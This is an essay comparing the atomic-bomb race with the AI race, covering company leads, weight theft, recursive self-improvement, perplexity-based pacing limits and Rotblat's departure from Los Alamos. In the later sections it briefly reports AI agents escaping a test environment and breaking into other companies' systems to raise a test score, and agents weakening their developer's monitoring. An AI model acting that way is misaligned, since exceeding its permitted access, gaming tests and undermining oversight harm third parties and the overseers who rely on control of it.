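Even a builder much safer than its rivals does no good by finishing first unless it can use its lead. People who argue "better us first" assume that it can. The physics of the bomb at least made it clear who was first, but each AI model is only somewhat better than the last, competitors release similar ones within months, and there is no agreement on what would count as finishing.

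### Why the bomb had a finishing line

A lump of uranium-235 explodes only above a certain size, its critical mass. In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they can split another nucleus. A bigger lump has less surface in proportion to its volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escape. At the critical mass, each fission causes one more on average.

A chain reaction changes abruptly around the point where each fission causes one other. If each causes 0.9 others on average, one fission leads to about ten in total, too few to notice. If each causes two, eighty rounds of doubling split about 10²⁴ nuclei, the number in half a kilogram of uranium. Each round takes roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second.

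Ord explains that the uranium bomb worked like a gun, with an explosive charge driving one subcritical piece into another. Plutonium from a reactor contains an impurity that tends to start the reaction too early, while the pieces are still coming together. The heat would then push the pieces apart after a weak explosion, called a fizzle. Los Alamos therefore had to develop implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it.

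The test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 showed that implosion worked. From then until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb. But it gained less from this four-year monopoly than one might expect, because it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947.

### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test started a new race, because some American officials and physicists argued that the country now had to build a far bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light nuclei. Designers can make the explosion larger by adding fuel, since fusion fuel has no critical mass.

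In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. They gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years, but warned that the programme would divert reactor capacity from making plutonium. Their deeper objections were moral. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that America could set an example by not making it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it, and thought instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

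The majority also answered the argument that the Russians might build a hydrogen bomb first. They wrote that an American programme would not deter the Russians, and that if the Russians ever used a hydrogen bomb, America could retaliate about as effectively with its atomic bombs. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls had used the need to be able to retaliate as a reason to build a bomb, but the majority thought America already had that ability. Conant had insisted on being first in 1941, when America had no bomb of its own to answer a German one. By 1949 it had a stockpile, and he was among the firmest opponents of the hydrogen bomb.

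Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence, Atomic Energy Commissioner Lewis Strauss and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported developing the hydrogen bomb. Strauss told Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up the weapon on moral grounds. The chiefs thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have it if the United States did not, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson doubted that a hostile government would follow an American example and disarm. Truman met his advisers for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. According to an official who took part, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice.

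Later evidence partly supports both sides. Soviet physicists had begun work on fusion before Truman decided, and Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of their bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But the committee was largely right about retaliation. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device of about 10 megatons and a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons. The fission bomb was more powerful than the partly thermonuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested nine months later, so America could have matched the Soviet bomb without a hydrogen bomb.

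Ord's dates for the first five nuclear powers show how little a lead at one stage guaranteed at the next.

| Country | First fission bomb | First fusion bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 (a true fusion bomb in 1955) |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 |

The American lead over the Soviet Union shrank from four years with the fission bomb to between one and three with the fusion bomb. France had a fission bomb four years before China did, but China had a fusion bomb before France.

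### How far ahead the leading AI companies are

AI has no accepted equivalent of a critical mass. People can instead measure how long ago the leader could do what a follower can do now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that scores models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

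How far open-weight models trail the leading closed ones depends on what the test measures. In October, Epoch AI's Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was as good at hacking as the leading closed models had been six to seven months earlier. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the general gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth.

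All these figures compare open-weight models with models that companies sell. A leader's lead over its closest commercial competitor is probably smaller. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make their true lead over open-weight models longer.

### What a lead of three months can buy

A company can use its lead to do safety work, influence the rules, or dominate others. The time it gains for safety work is the easiest of these to calculate. In 2025, Amodei wanted a two-year lead over China and meant to spend six months of it on safety. A three-month lead would be half as long as the safety work alone.

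Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is three months ahead. Its new model carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if released at once, and each month of safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. A careless competitor reaches the same ability three months later and releases its model immediately, also at a 10% risk. The leader releases as soon as the competitor catches up, and the two risks are independent.

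| What the leader does | Risk from its model | Risk from the competitor's | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases at once | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Spends three months on safety | 5.1% | 10% | 14.6% |
| Spends two months, because the competitor stole its methods and caught up early | 6.4% | 10% | 15.8% |
| Spends three months and gives its safety methods to the competitor, which uses them | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10% |

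Three months of care lower the total risk by about four points. Sharing the methods lowers it by nearly five more, which is consistent with the idea of a race to the top. But the careful company has used up its lead, so it has no spare time when the next model is ready unless it has pulled ahead again.

Anthropic recently used some of its lead to work on safety. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. That is about half of Anthropic's three-month lead over the best open-weight model.

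A company may not need a lead to influence its rivals. When OpenAI published confidential measurements of its models' progress in November, Anthropic, whose model led Raschka's index, published its own within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, described this as responding in kind. OpenAI had changed what Anthropic did while trailing it on the index. In the 1940s, by contrast, the United States could not get the Baruch Plan accepted even with a monopoly on nuclear weapons.

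Dominance depends on how much better the leader's AI becomes during its lead. Epoch AI's general index of AI ability has been rising by about 16.6 points a year, so a three-month lead amounts to about four points. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would amount to about eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An eight-point lead is a clear commercial advantage, but hardly enough to overpower another state. A short lead could be decisive only if progress became many times faster.

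### How secrets shorten a lead

Spying perhaps saved the Soviet programme a year or two, and it began early. In September 1941, Ord writes, John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report at about the time American scientists first saw the report. By one Soviet estimate, the spies eventually supplied about 10,000 typed pages.

Even official publications revealed secrets. In August 1945 the American government released an account of the project to establish what scientists could discuss in public. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which products of the reaction build up and slow or stop it. The second edition left the sentence out, and Soviet readers who compared the two line by line learned from the omission that the subject was important.

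Ord concludes that an AI developer with security as tight as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. Competitors would then be close behind, leaving the leader almost no time to work on safety. He therefore thinks safety research has to happen alongside capabilities work, because a company that leaves it until the end may have lost its lead by then.

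Theft could hurt an AI company more than it hurt the United States. Soviet physicists with stolen designs still had to build reactors and purify plutonium, and they needed four years. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it. But Ord's range comes from only one case. The Soviet Union had unusually good recruits, many of them convinced communists, and the other wartime powers achieved far less by spying.

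Secrecy also makes danger harder to assess. When METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied Anthropic's progress in 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders needed that same evidence to judge how dangerous the pace had become.

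### Recursive self-improvement as a threshold

The best candidate for a critical mass in AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. This closely resembles a chain reaction. Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers make another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the improvements add up to only twice the first one, and if *k* is 0.9, to ten times. If *k* is more than 1, each improvement is larger than the last, and progress accelerates until chips, data or ideas run short. A company that passed that point three months before anyone else might soon be far ahead.

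In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Quartz describes a survey of 130 employees in which the median respondent estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Anthropic said that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

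The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that more AI-written code made the technology helpful but did not amount to "a great leap". The computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". They had some reason for suspicion, since Anthropic had filed for its share offering days earlier. Giansiracusa was right that code is weak evidence, because engineers can write eight times as much of it without making models improve any faster if experiments or good ideas are the bottleneck.

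METR tested the claim more directly by measuring how fast the models themselves were improving, and Lorica (2026) summarises the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Over 11 weeks, the researchers examined internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. They were less sure about tasks without clear answers. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

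These results are hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, but they don't show that AI has reached a critical mass, because progress can double in speed once and then settle at the new rate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so *k* above 1 is a real possibility, though nobody has measured *k*.

People who have seen similar evidence also disagree about which warning lines Anthropic has crossed, whereas no one had to debate whether the bomb in New Mexico had exploded. The company's safety policy uses the term "dramatic acceleration" for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, when AI is plausibly the cause. Days after Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach that point, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that it already had.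 She works at METR but did not take part in the study. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

A round of fission is too quick for anyone to intervene, but a new generation of AI models takes weeks or months, which gives its builders time to act. A company can also choose to lengthen the interval. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. But other countries would find it harder to check for cheating than Fermi and Rabi expected with the hydrogen bomb. Anthropic points out that a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo.

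### Drawing a line with perplexity

AI development has no clear natural finishing line, so some people at the AI companies want to agree on one as a way of pacing the technology. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose the four tokens that came next had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers also use its logarithm, which they call the loss.

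Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed shared limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls human control both the reason to keep building AI and the reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. However, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the rules.

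OpenAI's own figures show a weakness in perplexity as a measure of intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but most of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

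Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that he welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw three problems with limits based on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

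Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would also measure a finished model's ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

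In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight models from 2025 and 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the open-weight frontier. If the same holds at the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of improvement. Ivanov doubts that the result will transfer neatly, and the limit might slow progress even less, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways to advance their models.

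Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would do more good than harm if a competent third party judged compliance. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks, such as training a model never to write the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite without making it much less capable. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company could then use all of these methods at once if the limit lapsed or if it broke the limit. Thieves could also pass the methods to a developer that had never agreed to the limit.

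## The bomb had one test and one use; AI has no equivalent

The builders of the atomic bomb could find out whether they had succeeded by exploding one, so nobody had to negotiate what counted as success. A demonstrative use is a single event that proves a technology works, shows everyone what it does and achieves its builders' purpose. The Manhattan Project spread these three functions over several events, and its scientists argued about how to do so, although people tend to remember Hiroshima as a single demonstrative use.

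### Proof, display and purpose in 1945

The test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 proved that the bomb worked, but only to insiders and only for the plutonium design. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, wrote that nobody wanted to try the plutonium bomb for the first time over enemy territory. If it failed there, America would lose the advantage of surprise and Japan might recover the plutonium. Carr (2020) explains in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* that the project never tested a complete uranium bomb before using one to destroy Hiroshima, because laboratory experiments had already made the scientists certain that it would work.

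The army hid the test from the public. It had prepared false press releases, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a New Mexico newspaper reported that an ammunition store had blown up at an air base without hurting anyone.

The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the test. Most Americans learned that the bomb existed from the White House's *Press Release Alerting the Nation About the Atomic Bomb* (1945), which came out sixteen hours after the attack. By Ord's figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 140,000 people within five months, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60% as many.

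It is harder to say whether the bombings achieved their purpose. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, but the Soviet Union had declared war on Japan between the two attacks. The attacks and the declaration all fell between 6 and 9 August, so their effects are hard to separate. The Nuclear Museum's *To Demonstrate, or not to Demonstrate?*, a note on an article by Wellerstein, gives the Soviet declaration more weight in Japan's response than Hiroshima. Most of the physicists had joined the project to protect the Allies from a German bomb rather than to end the Pacific war, and Germany had surrendered in May.

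### The argument over a demonstration

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory proposed showing the bomb to the world without attacking anyone. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) reasoned that secrecy could not protect America for long, because scientists in other countries knew the basic physics. They thought rivals might catch up in three or four years, and the Soviet Union took four. They argued that only international control could prevent an arms race, and that it would require other countries to trust the United States, which they would hardly do if it had built such a weapon in secret and then used it on a city without warning.

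The Chicago scientists therefore wanted to explode the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations. They thought America could still use it on Japan afterwards if those nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. They pointed out that the country had large stocks of poison gas and did not use them.

If international control had little chance, however, Franck and colleagues opposed even an early demonstration, because an arms race would begin no later than the morning after it. They thought America should instead keep quiet and extend its lead while other countries could only guess whether a bomb was possible. Stalin's reaction to Hiroshima soon confirmed their view that showing a weapon to the world also speeds up rival programmes.

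James Franck, the group's chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stimson may never have seen it. Arthur Compton added a covering note, objecting that the world would have no adequate warning about future wars if nobody used the bomb in this one. In July Edward Teller suggested that using the bomb might help people see how terrible it was. Most of the project's scientists feared instead that an attack would set a precedent. Ord presumes that both effects are real and does not know which is stronger. Later events fit both views, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but several more have built them.

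The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use, asked its scientific panel to look for a demonstration that would kill nobody and still make Japan surrender. Franck had a different aim. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) points out that a demonstration was originally meant to prepare for arms control after the war, whereas the panel considered its effect on Japan's government. The panel replied on 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that it could suggest no technical demonstration likely to end the war. The panel may have been right about Japan, but its reply did not answer the Chicago scientists, who had never claimed that a demonstration would end the war.

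The panel also advised the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask them how they could cooperate. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, the Interim Committee agreed on 21 June with the panel's advice about using the bomb. It decided that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviets at the Allied summit in Potsdam. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that Truman avoided telling the Soviets clearly about the bomb at the summit.

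Leo Szilard, one of the seven Chicago scientists, then tried to reach the president directly. In his first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, he asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It collected 59 signatures, and he rewrote it to attract more. In *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), he asked only that America publish detailed surrender terms and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bomb. He dated it 17 July, the day after the New Mexico test, and 70 people signed it. They wrote that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America, and that America's lead now carried "the obligation of restraint".

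Truman never saw the petition. Ord writes that it went through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it. The Nuclear Museum blames the military and adds that nobody told Truman that a demonstration was an option. Officials later sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important", and Groves fired many of them. The panel's advice on use had more success, but the Interim Committee had recommended bombing Japan before the panel replied. The builders therefore had little control over the bomb's use, whether or not they supported it.

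### A year of radical plans

The bombings did change what politicians were willing to discuss. In 1944 Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to accept international control of the bomb, without success. Zaidi and Dafoe find that serious thinking about control sped up dramatically only after Hiroshima made the bomb public. By March 1946 a committee set up by the State Department had a plan, drafted largely by Oppenheimer, for an international authority that would own every uranium mine. Fear of the bomb helped make such a proposal acceptable, as did the experience of a terrible war, America's new influence and the scientists' campaigning.

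The United States and the Soviet Union put forward official plans within days of each other that June. They compare with Oppenheimer's as follows.

| Plan | International control | Existing American bombs | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson–Lilienthal (March 1946), largely by Oppenheimer | A UN authority owns all mines, refineries and dangerous plants | America hands over its facilities in phases; the fate of the bombs is unclear | Plants spread among countries, so that nobody gains much if the system collapses |
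| Baruch (June 1946), the official American plan | The authority runs only dangerous activities and inspects or licenses the rest | America gives up little until after a survey of Soviet resources | Swift punishment, with no veto in the UN Security Council |
| Gromyko (June 1946), the Soviet reply | UN committees share information and check compliance | America destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect | Each country's own laws, and the veto remains |

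Ten countries supported the Baruch Plan in the final vote in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because several causes worked against the plan at once. Control had to come in stages, and the first stage favoured America. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that his country was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards, their uranium reserves and their scientific progress, before it decided whether to go on playing. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

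Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials had little fear of an arms race because they expected to win it. Groves usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. In February 1946 news of Soviet spying reduced public support for cooperation, and by the middle of the year the American government was negotiating only for propaganda. Officials in Washington had seriously considered international control for less than a year.

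Seeing what the bomb did convinced people that it was terrible, but not that they should share control of it. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret with other countries, although 90% expected those countries to build a bomb soon anyway. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan for international control. They caution that this is a single case and that they had far less evidence about Soviet decisions than American ones. The case is good evidence that a shock can make radical proposals respectable, but not that a shock is enough to get them adopted.

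### ChatGPT, Mythos and the agent breaches

More than a billion people now use AI, and no single act would count as "getting there first". Zaidi and Dafoe warned that a future technology might not cause visceral harm before governments tried to control it. AI's nearest equivalents to the bomb's test and use have been the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 and the breaches by OpenAI's agents that summer.

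ChatGPT was a display of technology that already worked. It showed the public what a language model could do and executives how much one might earn, but it did much less to show governments the danger. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), recalls that people who judged AI by its abilities at the time thought it resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency, so it was hard to convince policymakers that it needed regulation. The release also did not achieve OpenAI's stated purpose of making AGI benefit everyone, and it gave OpenAI more determined competitors.

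Anthropic's Mythos model provided proof of one dangerous ability. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic revealed on 7 April that the unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. The news pushed the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Amodei wrote that Mythos "proves beyond doubt" that AI models matter to the strategy of nations. Epoch AI's review supports him more clearly on exploiting flaws than on finding them.

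Most people could not test the model themselves because Anthropic had held it back as a precaution. Similarly, only insiders saw the proof from the New Mexico test, but the army lied about its result, while Anthropic announced its own.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems while trying to get a better score on the test. Axios reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Existing calls for a slowdown grew louder. This unplanned demonstration showed developers that they could lose control of their agents, but it was harder for the public to grasp than a destroyed city.

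OpenAI decided when to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic decided who could use Mythos, so both companies had much more control over what the world saw, and when, than the Chicago scientists did. The breaches are an important exception, because OpenAI's staff had not decided to have its agents attack anyone.

### Whether gradual exposure is safer

The absence of an AI Hiroshima may be good news, because a society that meets a technology through everyday use can discover its faults while they are small and write rules to fit them. Altman suggested that developers might have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden" around each new level of ability. Amodei argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless requirements and missed the main dangers, because nobody yet knew what form those dangers would take. Anthropic therefore first supported laws that made companies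 disclose their safety procedures and tests, then asked for mandatory testing in 2026, once Amodei thought the risks had clearly arrived.

The early atomic age offers some support for the argument that AI companies should learn in public. Secrecy was so tight that in January 1946 American war planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Outside researchers are much more likely to notice such a mistake about a product that anyone can use. The agent breaches also fit this argument, because OpenAI could study a limited loss of control and try to prevent a worse one. But OpenAI's October account of agents weakening its monitoring shows that the problem persisted.

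Learning from use works only if people learn faster than AI changes. Amodei thinks recent policy is at least a year behind the technology. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Within a year of Hiroshima, by contrast, Truman signed a law on the domestic control of atomic energy.

Gradual use also makes a technology harder to give up. According to Axios, shares tied to expectations about AI make up about 40% of the American stock market and a record third of the country's wealth. Few people's savings depended on the atomic bomb in 1946. Society also learns little from models that companies keep to themselves, and it cannot safely learn by trial and error about a disaster that would happen only once. Gradual exposure therefore works well against software flaws and other harms that start small,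 but it is a poor defence against a sudden and permanent loss of control.

### Whether a company must name the act that would end the danger

Frisch and Peierls could say that a British bomb was meant to stop Hitler from using a German one. AI companies find it harder to say what they would do with the AI they hope to build first. Finishing first would not by itself stop a careless company from causing an accident later. Some AI safety researchers use the term "pivotal act" for a step that would remove this danger, for example by preventing anyone else from building such a system.

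The 1940s suggest why a company might not want to name its pivotal act. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that America had to choose between an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and exclusive supremacy for itself and its allies. Supremacy alone did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list a successful preventive strike on the Soviet programme among the few events that might have changed the outcome, but the American public opposed preventive war. A company that promised to disable its rivals' computers would be announcing an attack, and might provoke one against itself.

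Deciding how much AI would be enough is also difficult. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons lose most of their strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious threshold of this kind, so a company or government could always find a reason to want a longer lead.

A company that builds AI to study frontier models or improve its rivals' conduct can do some good every year without ever finishing first, so it does not need a plan to end the race. A company that builds AI to keep democracies ahead of autocracies does have to explain how that lead would make the world safe, because otherwise the same argument would justify building more powerful AI forever.

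Of Groves's two choices, an enforceable agreement is the easier one for a company to defend in public. The company could say it aims to help governments establish a rule that nobody may build a dangerously powerful system without proving it safe. Governments would have to make that rule, and a company could press for it without having the most powerful model.

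## When to stop

The "better us first" argument excuses dangerous work only while the reason for the work holds, so the builder has to be ready to stop when it no longer does. The Manhattan Project's original reason disappeared in late 1944, when an American intelligence mission found that Germany had no bomb. General Groves kept the work going at full speed, and almost everyone stayed. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left for moral reasons.

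### Why Rotblat joined and why he left

Rotblat realised in March 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible, and at first he rejected the idea. He later told the historian Martin Sherwin that he needed months to work out a justification, which was that a British bomb would deter Hitler. That August he took his rough calculations to his professor in Poland, Ludwik Wertenstein. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with them, but said that he would not do such work himself and that Rotblat must follow his own conscience. Rotblat got back to Liverpool two days before the war began. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and Rotblat then put his scruples aside and proposed the research to James Chadwick, who ran the physics department.

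Both men later went to Los Alamos, where Groves often dined with the Chadwicks. In *Rotblat Account*, taken from a 1985 essay, Rotblat wrote that at one such dinner in March 1944 Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. To Rotblat this felt like the betrayal of an ally, because thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front. He admitted that he might not have the exact words. In 1989 he remembered Groves saying "one purpose of this project", a weaker claim, since Groves could have feared Germany as well.

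Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. The size of the American effort had already made him doubt that Germany, at war on several fronts, could match it, but he couldn't rule out a German short cut. In October 1944 Chadwick told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and within days Rotblat asked to leave. Sherwin questioned the date, because the Americans found their decisive evidence only in November. Rotblat stood by the October date, and the British did have earlier information. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British atomic scientists knew by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they heard.

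The army made it hard for Rotblat to leave, and even harder for him to explain why he was leaving. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos showed Chadwick a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Agents had followed Rotblat to Santa Fe, where he had been helping a young woman in distress. Chadwick had given him permission, but the trips broke the security rules. The agents had also invented conversations, with dates he could disprove. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone his reason for going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, and a box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York.

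Rotblat did not tell this story publicly until 1985, and historians have since questioned parts of it. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports an argument by the biographer Andrew Brown that the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to take British citizenship, and Groves had made an exception for him. In December 1944 Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to go home and see Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Chadwick could calm the dispute by removing everyone who was not British. Rotblat had warned that he was leaving out "extraneous personal elements" that had some importance.

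The Nuclear Museum biography gives Groves's remark as one of the two main reasons Rotblat left. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, doubts that it mattered that much, since Rotblat waited until December. Norris also found that Rotblat visited Groves's Washington office on 25 February 1944, before going to Los Alamos. Rotblat remembered arriving at Los Alamos in January, so his memory for dates was imperfect. Brown's argument helps explain why the British let Rotblat go, but not why he asked to leave. By Rotblat's account, Chadwick at first told him he should not leave. The German news remains the best explanation of his timing.

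### Why the others stayed

Rotblat asked why other scientists who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the calculations would come true. These scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign against its further use once there was peace. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all of these people as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

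This list comes from private conversations, many of them long after the war, so it is one man's impression. CERN Courier also reports that few people at the laboratory questioned carrying on. Only three weeks separated the test from Hiroshima, so scientists who put off the question until they had seen an explosion had almost no time to influence the answer.

In *Why would anyone build it?* (2026), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita looks in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons people build what they fear. He lists several that he also hears from AI developers. Some scientists thought the discovery was inevitable, so they saw no point in asking whether to build the bomb. Some thought the enemy would build it. Governments came to see the weapon as a mark of national power. Even people who understood the danger could not quite believe in it. The chemist Frederick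 Soddy told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled atomic energy could destroy the earth, but he did not think it likely. Tallarita recognises the same disbelief in himself, because he has worried about superintelligence since 2015 and the worry has not changed any of his important decisions.

Of these reasons, only fear of the enemy could end with Germany's failure. Chadwick had decided in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, and he said in 1969 that he had taken sleeping pills every night since. He gave Rotblat the news that freed Rotblat to leave, but he kept leading the British mission himself. Tallarita concludes that if superintelligence is possible, people will very probably build it for some of the same reasons. A history of the people who built the bomb is better evidence about staying than about leaving, but it suggests that few people would stop just because a rival had disappeared.

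### What would release an AI company

The companies have given several reasons for building AI, and a different fact would remove each of them.

| Reason for building | What would remove it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less careful companies would otherwise lead | The others become as careful, or the company becomes as careless as they are | Anthropic appears more careful, but by a small margin |
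| Safety research needs frontier models | Researchers can study such models without working for a company that builds them | Outside evaluators have begun working inside Anthropic |
| A good example improves competitors | Laws require the same practices of everyone | Some American states require safety frameworks; Amodei wants a much broader federal law |
| Authoritarian states would get there first | A verified agreement, or a lead too large to lose | China and the United States have talked about guardrails but have no such agreement |

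All of these are matters of degree, and none will be settled by a discovery like the captured papers that showed Germany had no bomb. People can disagree for years about how careful a competitor is or how large a lead has to be.
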